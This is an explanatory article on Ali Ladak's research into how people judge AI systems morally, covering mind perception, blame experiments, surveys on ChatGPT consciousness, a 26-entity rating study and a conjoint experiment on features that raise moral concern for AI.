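# Ali Ladak's research on the moral psychology of artificial intelligence

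## The research line and the 2024 review of how people judge AI morally

Ali Ladak is a researcher in moral psychology who studies how people attribute minds, moral responsibility and moral worth to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of this work consists of surveys and online experiments. Participants read about a robot, a chatbot or a self-driving car and then rate how well it can plan, how much it can feel, whether it deserves blame for a harm, or how wrong it would be to harm it. The ratings measure what participants believe about AI. Whether an AI system has feelings, and what anyone would owe it, is a separate philosophical question, which Ladak addressed in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?* (2023).

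Ladak works at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, and at the University of Edinburgh. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a study in which participants rated 26 AI and non-AI entities, lists both affiliations. Two of Ladak's main co-authors, Steve Loughnan and Matti Wilks, are psychologists at Edinburgh. Loughnan had earlier studied how people judge the minds and moral status of the animals they eat, and Wilks studies what shapes how much moral value people place on others. Jacy Reese Anthis, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-founded the Sentience Institute, and Wilks sits on its advisory board, according to the institute's announcement of the 2025 study. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist known for work on speciesism (giving beings different moral worth because of their species), joined Ladak for later research on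 whether people would see AI as sentient (capable of positive or negative experiences).

The institute began studying AI out of concern about suffering. Its researchers use the term "moral circle" for the boundary around the entities that people think deserve moral consideration. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, a post that Ladak co-edited, Pauketat (2021) states the premise that the future may contain vast numbers of sentient artificial entities, that people may fail to take them into account, and that widening the circle is a key strategy for reducing that risk. There was little evidence on what people thought about such entities. For *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) screened 2,692 search results and kept 294 relevant items. Scholars in philosophy or ethics were lead authors of 82 of these, legal scholars of 49,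 and psychologists of 20.

An organisation that hopes to see the moral circle widen has a stake in research on how wide it is. Several of the studies are preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses before they had results. This limits how much that stake can bias the findings, but it doesn't prevent the stake from influencing which questions the researchers ask.

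### Agents, patients and two dimensions of mind

A moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong and bear responsibility for it, such as a driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. A moral patient is an entity that others can treat rightly or wrongly, such as a newborn baby, whom nobody would blame for causing harm. Most adults are both, and Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, note that people perceive the two roles as matters of degree. An adult has more moral agency than a child and will more often take the blame for harm, while a child will often seem to have more moral patiency because it is more vulnerable.

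The usual explanation of why people see an entity in one role or the other comes from a 2007 study in the journal *Science* by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They surveyed 2,399 people online about 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. Participants compared the characters in pairs on one of 18 mental capacities, deciding for instance which of the two was better able to feel something, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*. Their answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. This overturned the traditional picture of a single scale from less mind to more, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, joy and other feelings. Agency, in this mental sense, covers self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought.

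According to the theory, people who perceive agency in an entity hold it responsible, and people who perceive experience in it think it deserves protection from harm. However, Ladak and colleagues point out in their preprint *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* that both dimensions were associated with moral patiency in the 2007 data, and experience was only the stronger predictor. The link between agency and responsibility is also somewhat circular, because "morality" was one of the capacities that made up the agency dimension. Other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, though the two-dimensional structure has held up in research on robots.

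People placed the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of a dead person. If the theory is right, people should be more willing to blame a machine than to protect it.

### The 2024 review

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks, 2024) reviews research on how people judge AI morally. It appeared in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, online in 2023 and in print in 2024. It covers how far people see AIs as moral agents and as moral patients, how they feel about such AIs, and which characteristics of the perceiver and the AI affect these responses. Ladak and his colleagues found that many factors contribute, including some that also shape moral judgments about humans, such as mind perception, and some specific to AI, such as identifying as a science-fiction fan.

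Studies cited in Ladak and colleagues' 2025 paper suggest that people attribute some moral agency to AIs, but less moral patiency. When Monroe and colleagues asked how much blame five entities deserved for breaking norms, an "advanced robot" received the least, behind a normal human and a cyborg, but its rating was still close to the midpoint of the scale. Lima and colleagues asked participants about 11 possible rights for AIs. Most people weakly supported protection against cruelty and did not support the other ten. This difference is roughly what the 2007 results for the robot would lead one to expect.

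An AI's features affect both judgments. People hold more autonomous crime-prediction systems more responsible for their decisions, and they are more willing to punish robots that look human. They also perceive more feeling in robots built for companionship than in robots built for profit, and in one experiment they were more inclined to protect the companion robots from electric shocks. Robots that seem too human also make people uneasy, a reaction called the "uncanny valley". Ladak, Harris and Anthis later compared the effects of a range of such features in one large experiment, reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024).

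### Blaming a machine

Studies of blame show that people readily judge machines, but it is hard to know what they mean by those judgements. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven real events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the event ended in a violation and whether participants got information about the algorithm. When it did end in a violation, only 43.5 per cent of participants were sure that one had occurred. Participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when there was a violation than when there was not, but no more to the organisation, the programmer or the users. Because this result compares conditions, participants may still have thought the humans more at fault than the AI in both. They also credited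 the AI with moderate levels of awareness, intention and responsibility, and those who perceived more mind in it saw its conduct as more intentional and more wrong.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) used a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Across versions, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with AI that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each of 513 US participants read one of the 12 versions, about 43 people per version, and rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7.

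Whether Jarvis was a human, a robot or a company made no detectable difference to how wrong the action seemed (p = .758), but whether Jarvis knew of the risk did. Knowledge also had a large effect on blame (partial eta squared of .219, a measure of the share of variation that a factor accounts for). The type of agent had a small one (.038), with the robot getting somewhat less blame than the human or the company in most versions. Participants also blamed the robot *less* when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that participants sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. They may be right, but the evidence for a new psychological effect is thin, because the difference only just reached significance when the robot knew of the risk (p = .047) and missed it when the robot did not (p = .078).

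Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants meant it literally when they said that the robot "knew". They let participants choose weaker descriptions, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information", and found that people did not switch to a merely metaphorical sense. They take this as evidence that the attributions are sincere. However, participants in the relevant versions had just read in the story, stated as fact, that Jarvis knew, which weakens this evidence.

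Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) collected open-ended explanations in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* and found that participants more often denied agency to AIs, describing them as programmed and the outcome as therefore unintended. A blame score of 4 for a robot may not reflect the same attitude as a 4 for a farm manager. Blaming an AI can still have practical consequences. In a study covered by Scimex in *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, Minjoo Joo found that participants blamed an AI more when they perceived its mind as more human-like, and that when they had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less of it to the company.

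### Who extends moral consideration to AI

The science-fiction finding comes from a preregistered survey reported in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022). The researchers recruited 300 Americans online and analysed responses from 283 after an attention check. The sample was young (34 on average), 60 per cent female and mostly liberal. Participants answered questions about their personality, identity and attitudes, then about "robots/AI", a group the researchers defined broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains. The outcomes included how much mind people saw in AIs, whether they would exclude AIs from considerations of fairness, and how broad their moral circle was across 12 entities, most of them humans, animals or plants.

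Four predictors stood out: science-fiction fan identity (agreement with statements such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan"), techno-animism (the belief that technology has something like a spirit or life), substratism (prejudice against AIs because they are not biological) and positive emotion towards AIs. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. It also includes anthropomorphism, the general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, for comparison.

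| Predictor | Mind seen in future AIs | Moral exclusion of AIs | Breadth of moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction fan identity | .30 | −.36 | .07 (not significant) |
| Techno-animism | .28 | −.38 | .02 (not significant) |
| Substratism | −.30 | .48 | −.18 (not significant after correction) |
| Positive emotions | .19 | −.29 | .08 (not significant) |
| Anthropomorphism | .08 (not significant) | −.07 (not significant) | .07 (not significant) |
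| Variance explained by full model | 44% | 70% | 17% |

The right-hand column gives some support to the idea that fandom matters for AI in particular. Fans are more generous towards machines, rather than simply having large moral circles. The weak result for anthropomorphism is surprising, given how much earlier researchers had emphasized it.

Pauketat and Anthis entered their predictors in steps, and each coefficient controls only for predictors entered in the same step or earlier. The figure for science-fiction fans therefore accounts for age, politics and how often people deal with AI, among other things, but not for substratism or positive feelings about AI, which were entered later. A single survey also cannot show whether fandom leads people to care about AIs or whether people who already like the idea of thinking machines become fans. The 70 per cent in the middle column is partly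 due to wording. One substratism item says that artificial beings always count for less, morally, than humans, so agreement with it should predict excluding them from fairness.

Participants also attributed more mind to future AIs than to current ones, with averages of 55 and 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether AIs' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, they averaged 1.9 for current AIs and 3.2 for future ones. The current AIs were those of 2021, before ChatGPT, so Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks name the newest chatbots, and the more advanced AIs likely to follow them, as subjects for further research.

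### The other review, and why perceptions matter

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) published a longer review with the same title, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Annual Review of Psychology*. It also came out online in 2023. It adds a role beyond agent and patient, the moral proxy, which is a machine that people send to act for them, or hide behind, in dealings with other people. The review also covers how well people expect machines to perform. Respondents in a representative German sample guessed that human experts get 20 to 30 per cent of their predictions about loan defaults or reoffending wrong, which is probably an underestimate. They wanted machines to err less than 10 per cent of the time.

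The studies of blame that Bonnefon and colleagues review complicate the potato-field result. When a self-driving car crashes on its own, people blame it more than they would a human driver for a comparable crash. When a car and its human driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blame the human most. Discrimination by a machine angers people less than discrimination by a person, perhaps because they don't think the machine meant to discriminate. So there seems to be no general answer to whether people judge machines less harshly, and Bonnefon and colleagues say it is unclear how far the driving results apply to other domains.

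They also state that calling machines agents or patients does not commit them to any view of what machines really are. Comșa (2026), at Google DeepMind, argues in *AI and Consciousness* that impressions of AI minds are worth studying before anyone knows whether such minds exist, because only the impressions can be studied now. No theory of consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, is generally accepted even for humans, and the same system could count as conscious on one theory and not on another. Asking the AI does not help, because developers train models on human speech and then steer what the models say about themselves. But why people perceive consciousness in a chatbot, and what they do as a result, are ordinary questions for psychology.

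People's perceptions of AI have consequences whether or not they are accurate. Comșa draws a comparison with conservation, where appealing species attract more donations than less appealing ones in greater danger. In a 2023 survey, 26.8 per cent of US adults already supported legal rights for AI. People who perceive minds in AIs that have none may shift blame from companies to products, or grant protections that nothing needs. They may also overlook minds that do exist, and cause suffering without noticing. Comșa accepts this last point as a serious objection to looking at perception alone, since any experience an AI had would not depend on whether people believed in it.

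## How people rate the minds and moral roles of existing AI systems

Many of the studies in the 2024 review asked about a single AI, or about "AI" in general, so they could not show whether people see a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car as the same kind of thing. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the US to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. A similar comparison published by Jacobs and colleagues in 2022 covered only eight real AIs and no large language model (LLM) chatbots such as ChatGPT.

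### The 26-entity study

The AIs included three chatbots (ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental health app Wysa), the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, and AgentGPT, which carries out tasks on its own. They also included two game-playing systems, AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi) and Cicero (Diplomacy, a strategy game of negotiation and deception). The physical machines were the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the industrial robot Spot, the robotic puppy Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. The other entities were an adult, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

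Participants came from the online platform Prolific and matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers excluded 133 people who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each, so about 490 people rated each entity. Participants answered two questions on each of four qualities, on scales from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and the researchers averaged each pair of answers.

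| Quality | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" | "To what extent can this entity exercise self-control?" |
| Experience | "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" | The same question about pleasure |
| Moral agency | How "morally wrong" it would be for the entity to harm a person | How far it would "deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome" |
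| Moral patiency | "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" | "To what extent does this entity deserve to be treated with moral concern?" |

The next table shows the average scores of the lowest- and highest-rated AI systems, with the lowest-rated entity overall and the adult human for comparison.

| Quality | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
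| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla car, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Participants saw more agency in every AI than in the inanimate objects, but less than in an ant. Cicero scored clearly below the ant but did not differ significantly from a toddler, so the scores are not simply a ranking of intelligence. The ant's description mentioned building nests and defending the colony, which may have raised its score.

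Ratings of experience varied much less. The scores for ChatGPT, Siri and AgentGPT did not differ significantly from those for a rock or a hard drive, and even Jennie scored far below an ant.

Roomba's moral agency rating did not differ significantly from a crab's, ChatGPT's from a cat's, or the Tesla's from a chimpanzee's. Wysa, Sophia and Replika scored above every animal except the chimpanzee. Moral patiency ratings were lower, with all 14 AIs below the ant and far below the river.

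The scores for the plate and the rock are a useful check on the others. The plate scored 9 out of 100 for moral agency, though presumably very few people think a plate can do wrong. Part of every score therefore probably comes from people answering carelessly or reading the question in a way the researchers did not intend.

### How much perceived mind explains

Mind perception theory links agency to moral agency and experience to moral patiency. Ladak and colleagues tested this on the 14 AIs with regression models, which estimate how much a moral rating changes when a mind rating changes. For patiency, the model gives:

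predicted moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

Jennie's agency was 21.85 and its experience 16.87, so the prediction is 17.17 + 4.37 + 7.25, or about 29. Participants' average was 35.92, some 7 points higher. For Roomba the error runs the other way. Even if its agency had been as low as Jennie's, the equation would predict almost 24, and it scored 18.41. (The full model also has an adjustment for each entity and each participant. The equation shows what perceived mind alone would predict for a typical AI.)

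Something besides perceived mind must be raising concern for Jennie, the robot puppy, and lowering it for Roomba, the vacuum cleaner. Ladak and colleagues point out that the four AIs with the highest patiency ratings (Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla) all have physical bodies. But Roomba also has a body and was rated lowest, so a body is not enough by itself to produce a high rating.

The equation for moral agency is 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience, so an AI that seemed to have no mind at all would still score about 32. A hypothetical AI with the highest agency rating (Cicero's) and the highest experience rating (Jennie's) would score only 47, below the Tesla's actual score of 54.58. Cicero had the highest agency rating but scored higher on moral agency than only Roomba and AlphaZero.

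Perceived mind explained 11 per cent of the variance in moral agency and 18 per cent of the variance in moral patiency. Some of the remaining variance comes from differences between participants, including how they use a slider, and some from the imprecision of a two-question measure. The AIs also all scored low on experience, so differences in experience could explain little. When the researchers included all 26 entities, from a rock to an adult human, and allowed the effects to differ between AIs and other entities, the explained share rose to 48 per cent for patiency. It rose to only 16 per cent for moral agency, so perceived mind was still a poor predictor of which entities people held responsible.

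Among the AIs, experience predicted moral agency about as well as agency did, although the theory links moral agency to agency rather than experience. In the model with all 26 entities, experience had almost no relation to moral agency for the non-AIs (a coefficient of −0.01) and a small positive one for the AIs (0.10). Ladak and colleagues suggest that experience, which people mostly think AIs lack, may be especially important in moral judgments about them. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimate for AIs is unstable, rising to 0.26 in the AI-only model. Participants also gave their mind and moral ratings on the same page, so the correlations can't show that perceiving a mind causes the moral judgment.

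### Why a self-driving car seems so responsible

Ladak and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why people rated some AIs high in moral agency, none of which they tested. One is the severity of the harm an AI could do. The Tesla could kill someone, and Replika or Wysa could badly hurt a vulnerable user, while AlphaZero only plays chess. This explanation fits most of the ranking, but it fits Sophia less well, since Sophia was described as making speeches and facial expressions and still ranked near the top.

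Another explanation draws on what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. When a learning system causes harm that nobody could have predicted, it may be unclear which human, if any, is responsible. People may then hold the machine responsible because it was closest to the harm. However, participants read that the Tesla drives "with human supervision", so they had an obvious human to hold responsible, and they still gave the car the highest score of any AI. The explanation could still hold if people care more about what steered the car than about who was supposed to be watching.

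The last explanation is that people dislike machines making moral decisions, and so scrutinise the ones that do. Wysa, which counsels people in distress, fits this well. Cicero fits less well, because participants read that it uses deceptive strategies and still gave it a low score. Perhaps they didn't see deception in a board game as a moral matter. All three explanations predict a high score for the car, so the ranking does little to distinguish them. An experiment could do that by varying how serious the car's accident was, or whether there was a driver who could have stepped in.

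Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. A person who is asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm someone may think about how bad the accident would be, or about Tesla or the driver. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their two questions don't fully separate an AI from its owners, operators and developers. The patiency questions have the same weakness, because it is wrong to damage somebody else's car whether or not the car has interests. The researchers ran a supplementary analysis and concluded that this was unlikely to explain their findings, but they want future studies to ask about the humans directly.

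### Does the blame move away from developers?

A company could escape blame for its product if people blame the product instead. Ladak and colleagues say in their introduction that this risk may be serious if people attribute about as much moral agency to a chatbot or a car as to a corporation. Every AI scored far below the corporation, so the results are fairly reassuring by that standard.

The study also can't show whether people shift blame away from Tesla, because participants rated each entity separately and weren't asked how much they blamed Tesla. A person can hold both a car and its manufacturer fully responsible. Minjoo Joo's participants did blame the company less when they saw the AI as more human-like, but they had to divide the blame, so a larger share for the AI had to come from someone else's. Neither design shows whether this happens outside such a task, for instance when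 a jury sets damages.

Ladak and colleagues advise designers not to make AI systems seem too human in settings where they could do serious harm, and to tell users where responsibility might be unclear. The advice about responsibility looks more useful, because even if the regression coefficients were causal, making the Tesla seem 10 points less agentic would lower its moral agency rating by less than 3 points.

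### ChatGPT, the rock and the 67 per cent

Most Americans reportedly think ChatGPT might be conscious, which is odd if it seems no more able to feel than a rock. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67 per cent attributed some possibility of consciousness to it and 33 per cent attributed none.

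The 67 per cent are all the people who chose a number above 1, whether 5 or 95. The average across all participants was 25.56, which means that those who answered above 1 averaged about 38, still on the doubtful side of the scale. It is also unclear what a 38 means, because the ends of the scale suggest degrees of certainty, but Colombatto and Fleming also describe the answers as "varying degrees" of consciousness.

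None of this supports the claim that people believe ChatGPT is conscious. But Colombatto says in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". The stronger reading has since spread into the research literature, where *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites the result under the heading of "over-attribution" to LLMs.

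In a second study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) used the same scale to survey 410 US participants in July and August 2024. This time 57 per cent chose a number above 1, with an average of 21.51 and a median of 6. The same people gave ChatGPT an average rating of 12.25 on ten feelings, such as fear, happiness and guilt, and 59.39 on ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. They therefore saw ChatGPT as clever but with little or no emotional life, which is close to what Ladak and colleagues found.

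Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) reported results from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative US study with one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. It defined sentience for respondents as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. Ten per cent said ChatGPT was sentient. When asked whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8 per cent said yes, 42.2 per cent said no and 39.0 per cent were not sure.

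| Survey | What it asked about | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladak and colleagues | ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure | Two sliders, 0 to 100 | Not significantly different from a rock |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences | One scale, 1 to 100 | 67% above 1; mean 25.56 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | The same | The same | 57% above 1; mean 21.51; median 6 |
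| Pauketat and colleagues | Whether any existing AI is sentient | Yes, no or not sure | 18.8% yes; 39.0% not sure |

One person could consistently give all of these answers. Someone who thinks ChatGPT almost certainly feels nothing, but wouldn't rule out faint awareness, might choose 10 on the consciousness scale, which would put them in the 67 per cent. They would probably also answer "no" or "not sure" about sentience and leave the sliders for pain and pleasure near zero. The results also differ partly because consciousness is a broader concept than the capacity for pain and pleasure.

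Wording and scale may not fully explain why the results differ. The AIMS survey also used sliders, but its average rating for LLMs "having feelings" was 31.9, well above the experience scores in the other two slider studies. Its respondents rated LLMs as a class, not ChatGPT by name. Participants in the 26-entity study could also compare ChatGPT with cats, toddlers and rocks, which may have lowered its score. None of these surveys asked the same people the different questions in random order, which would be a direct test.

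Beliefs about consciousness may also have little effect on trust. Colombatto and colleagues had participants guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered them a chance to switch to what they thought was ChatGPT's answer. The answers actually came from earlier human participants. People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often. Those who saw more consciousness in it did not, and those who saw more emotion in it took its advice slightly less often.

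### Newer evidence

The 26-entity ratings now show how people saw an older set of systems. The description of ChatGPT, for instance, mentions only text conversation. People have also become more familiar with AI. The share of US adults who have heard or read a lot about it rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Almost half now use chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, according to Pew figures reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

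Colombatto and Fleming found in 2023 that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. In the 2024 data, chatbot use made no detectable difference, but users of companion apps such as Replika gave clearly higher ratings. It is unclear whether these apps persuade people or whether people who are open to machine minds seek them out.

A two-sentence description of an AI system may miss the effect of conversation on people's ratings. In an experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite, participants rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its answers to three prompts. In an earlier survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, self-reflection and expressions of emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make an LLM seem conscious, although they made it seem less conscious to some respondents.

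The evidence on trends is mixed. In the AIMS survey, people saw more mind in AIs and felt more moral concern for them in 2023 than in 2021. On Colombatto's scale, the share of people attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT fell from 67 to 57 per cent over the following year, which the researchers put down to differences between the samples. Comșa sees people becoming more willing to attribute consciousness to AI, though still far less than to living things.

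The most recent survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), asked members of the public and people who work on AI whether AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness, and whether they will need legal protections similar to human rights. About half of all respondents strongly rejected both ideas. That is close to the 43 per cent who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating in 2024, but the questions and samples differ too much to treat the two figures as a trend.

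Another problem with surveys that ask about "AI" in general is that respondents may have different things in mind. Pew Research Center reported in *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) that Americans now most often think of chatbots first, while about one in ten think of robots or science fiction. If these associations shift from year to year, average ratings of "AI" could change even if nobody's opinion of any particular system does.

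## Which features and instructions change moral concern for AI

To find out which features people respond to, Ladak and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly varied features. Comparing real products cannot separate the effects of individual features, because the products differ in many ways at once. The robot puppy Jennie, for instance, may have scored above Roomba because it looks like an animal or because it behaves like a pet.

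### The conjoint experiment

The researchers recruited 1,163 US adults through Prolific. They defined "artificial beings" broadly to include robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether these exist now or in the future. Each participant completed 13 tasks. In each task, they read descriptions of two artificial beings and chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm.

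Seven of the 11 features were popular in earlier research, and the researchers added four that people in a pretest had judged especially important. Each participant saw only seven features, the same seven in every task, to keep the tasks manageable. The 1,163 participants each completed 13 tasks with two beings per task, for a total of 30,238 profiles. Each feature appeared in about 19,000 of them.

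The profiles describe what a being does and never what it feels. They mention, for instance, how far it "expresses emotions". The researchers chose this wording because some people think that a machine could not have feelings at all. The paper gives this sample task:

| Feature | Being 1 | Being 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | To a great extent | To a great extent |
| Intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat |
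| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | Somewhat |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent | Somewhat |
| Complexity of its program | Somewhat | Not at all |
| Purpose | Subject of scientific experiments | Social companionship |
| Body | Robot-like | Human-like |

A participant who chooses Being 2 could have done so because of its body, its purpose or its moral judgment. A single choice cannot settle which, but thousands of choices can, because the features vary independently of one another. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in the probability that participants choose a being when one feature moves from its baseline level to another, averaged over the random combinations of the other features. For moral judgment:

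AMCE of "somewhat" = P(chosen, given "somewhat") − P(chosen, given "not at all")

This came to 11.3 percentage points. In the sample task, Being 2 gains those 11.3 points for its moral judgment, 9.3 for its more human body and 8.2 for its purpose, but loses 7.7 on cooperation and 5.5 on complexity. If the effects simply add up, it leads by about 16 points, and a little under two-thirds of participants would choose it.

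The next table gives the AMCEs in percentage points. The baseline is "not at all" for most features and "no physical body" for the body feature.

| Feature | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperation | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Damage avoidance | 6.7 | 12.2 |
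| Language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Complexity | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | (baseline) | 8.4 |

The being's purpose also mattered. Participants were less likely to choose a subject of scientific experiments (by 8.2 points), a being that works for a business (9.9 points) or one made for entertainment (11.5 points) than a social companion. All the effects in the study were statistically significant, but some that ranked next to each other were not clearly different in size. For instance, moral judgment did not have a significantly larger effect than emotion expression (p = .346).

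Intelligence is at the bottom of the table only because the researchers measured it differently. They left out "not at all" and used "somewhat" as the baseline, because a being with no intelligence could hardly recognise emotions or make moral judgments. Its 8.4-point effect should therefore be compared with the step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" for the other features. That step added 12.4 points for moral judgment, 7.7 for cooperation and 4.4 for autonomy, which puts intelligence somewhere in the middle.

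Later researchers have sometimes overstated these results. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists autonomy among four features that drive moral consideration, although its effect was one of the weaker ones. It also cites the experiment as evidence that the public judges AIs by behaviour and relationships rather than by verified consciousness. But no profile specified whether a being was conscious, so participants could not judge by that.

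### Good intentions or the capacity to feel?

Four of the five largest effects came from features that Ladak and colleagues call prosocial: moral judgment, emotion expression, emotion recognition and cooperation. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so give the most moral consideration to AIs that show good intentions.

This explanation is plausible for cooperation and moral judgment but fits emotion expression less well, since a being that expresses emotions might express anger or contempt. Participants may have chosen the AI that expresses emotions because they took the emotions to be real and thought that harm would hurt it, as mind perception theory predicts. An experiment could separate these explanations by specifying which emotions the AI expresses. If people mainly want reassurance, an AI that shows fear but never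 warmth should gain little moral concern. If they care about its capacity to feel, fear should increase their concern about as much as warmth does.

Damage avoidance had a fairly weak effect on moral concern, even though it might suggest that an AI feels pain. This is some evidence against the explanation that features increase moral concern by suggesting that an AI can feel. However, people may not see damage avoidance as a sign of feeling. For example, few people would conclude that a robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of falling because it stops at the top of the stairs.

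The researchers did not measure whether participants felt threatened. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier draft by Ladak, Harris and Anthis on the same data, includes two analyses that bear on the question. If very emotional or very human-looking AIs seem threatening, the step to the highest level of a feature should add less moral concern than the step before it. The researchers found no systematic sign of this. If concern depended on good intentions, emotion expression should matter more in a cooperative AI than in an uncooperative one, but they found no systematic interactions between features. Neither analysis is a strong test, since only about 38 per cent of participants saw any given pair of features, and a line of text about an imaginary being may not make anyone feel threatened.

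In the draft, the researchers explained the same results by "humanness", the idea that people care more about AIs the more human they seem in mind, looks and behaviour. This explains the effect of the human-like body, which the threat explanation does not. The experiment included no humans or animals for comparison, and the researchers cite evidence that people tend to place criminals outside their moral circle, so caring more about beings that behave well may be a general habit and have little to do with fear of machines.

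### Ranking AIs is not the same as caring about them

Participants had to choose one being in every task and could not answer that harming either would be fine, so the AMCEs describe a ranking. They could be equally large whether people thought harming any AI was trivial or gravely wrong. Absolute ratings suggest that most concern for AIs is weak. In the 26-entity study, Ladak and colleagues found less moral concern for every AI than for an ant.

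Ladak and colleagues checked whether the forced choice distorted the results by asking participants, after the tasks, whether it could ever be wrong to harm an artificial being. People who thought it could not be wrong responded to the features in much the same way as everyone else. The only difference was for intelligence, and it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the estimates are robust. But if people with no moral concern for AIs produce a similar ranking to people who have some, the ranking may partly measure something else, such as how human each being seems.

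A small follow-up study with 20 new participants was consistent with these findings. Ladak and colleagues asked them to explain their choices and what they understood by "harm". Almost half said they had picked AIs with features that made them seem more human. Participants understood harm broadly, as physical or psychological damage, and mostly gave reasons about the AI itself. This makes it less likely that participants were merely comparing two acts, such as kicking a robot and deleting a program, though 20 people are too few to show how common each kind of reason is.

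In an experiment reported in *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants played three rounds of a game with the language model GPT-4o. In each round they could earn a small bonus by harming the AI, which then vividly simulated suffering. On average they harmed it in only 1.4 rounds, although they generally doubted that AIs can suffer. But people don't always hold back out of concern for the AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that many participants called the harm "just wrong", or saw it as a mark of bad character or of a tendency to harm others.

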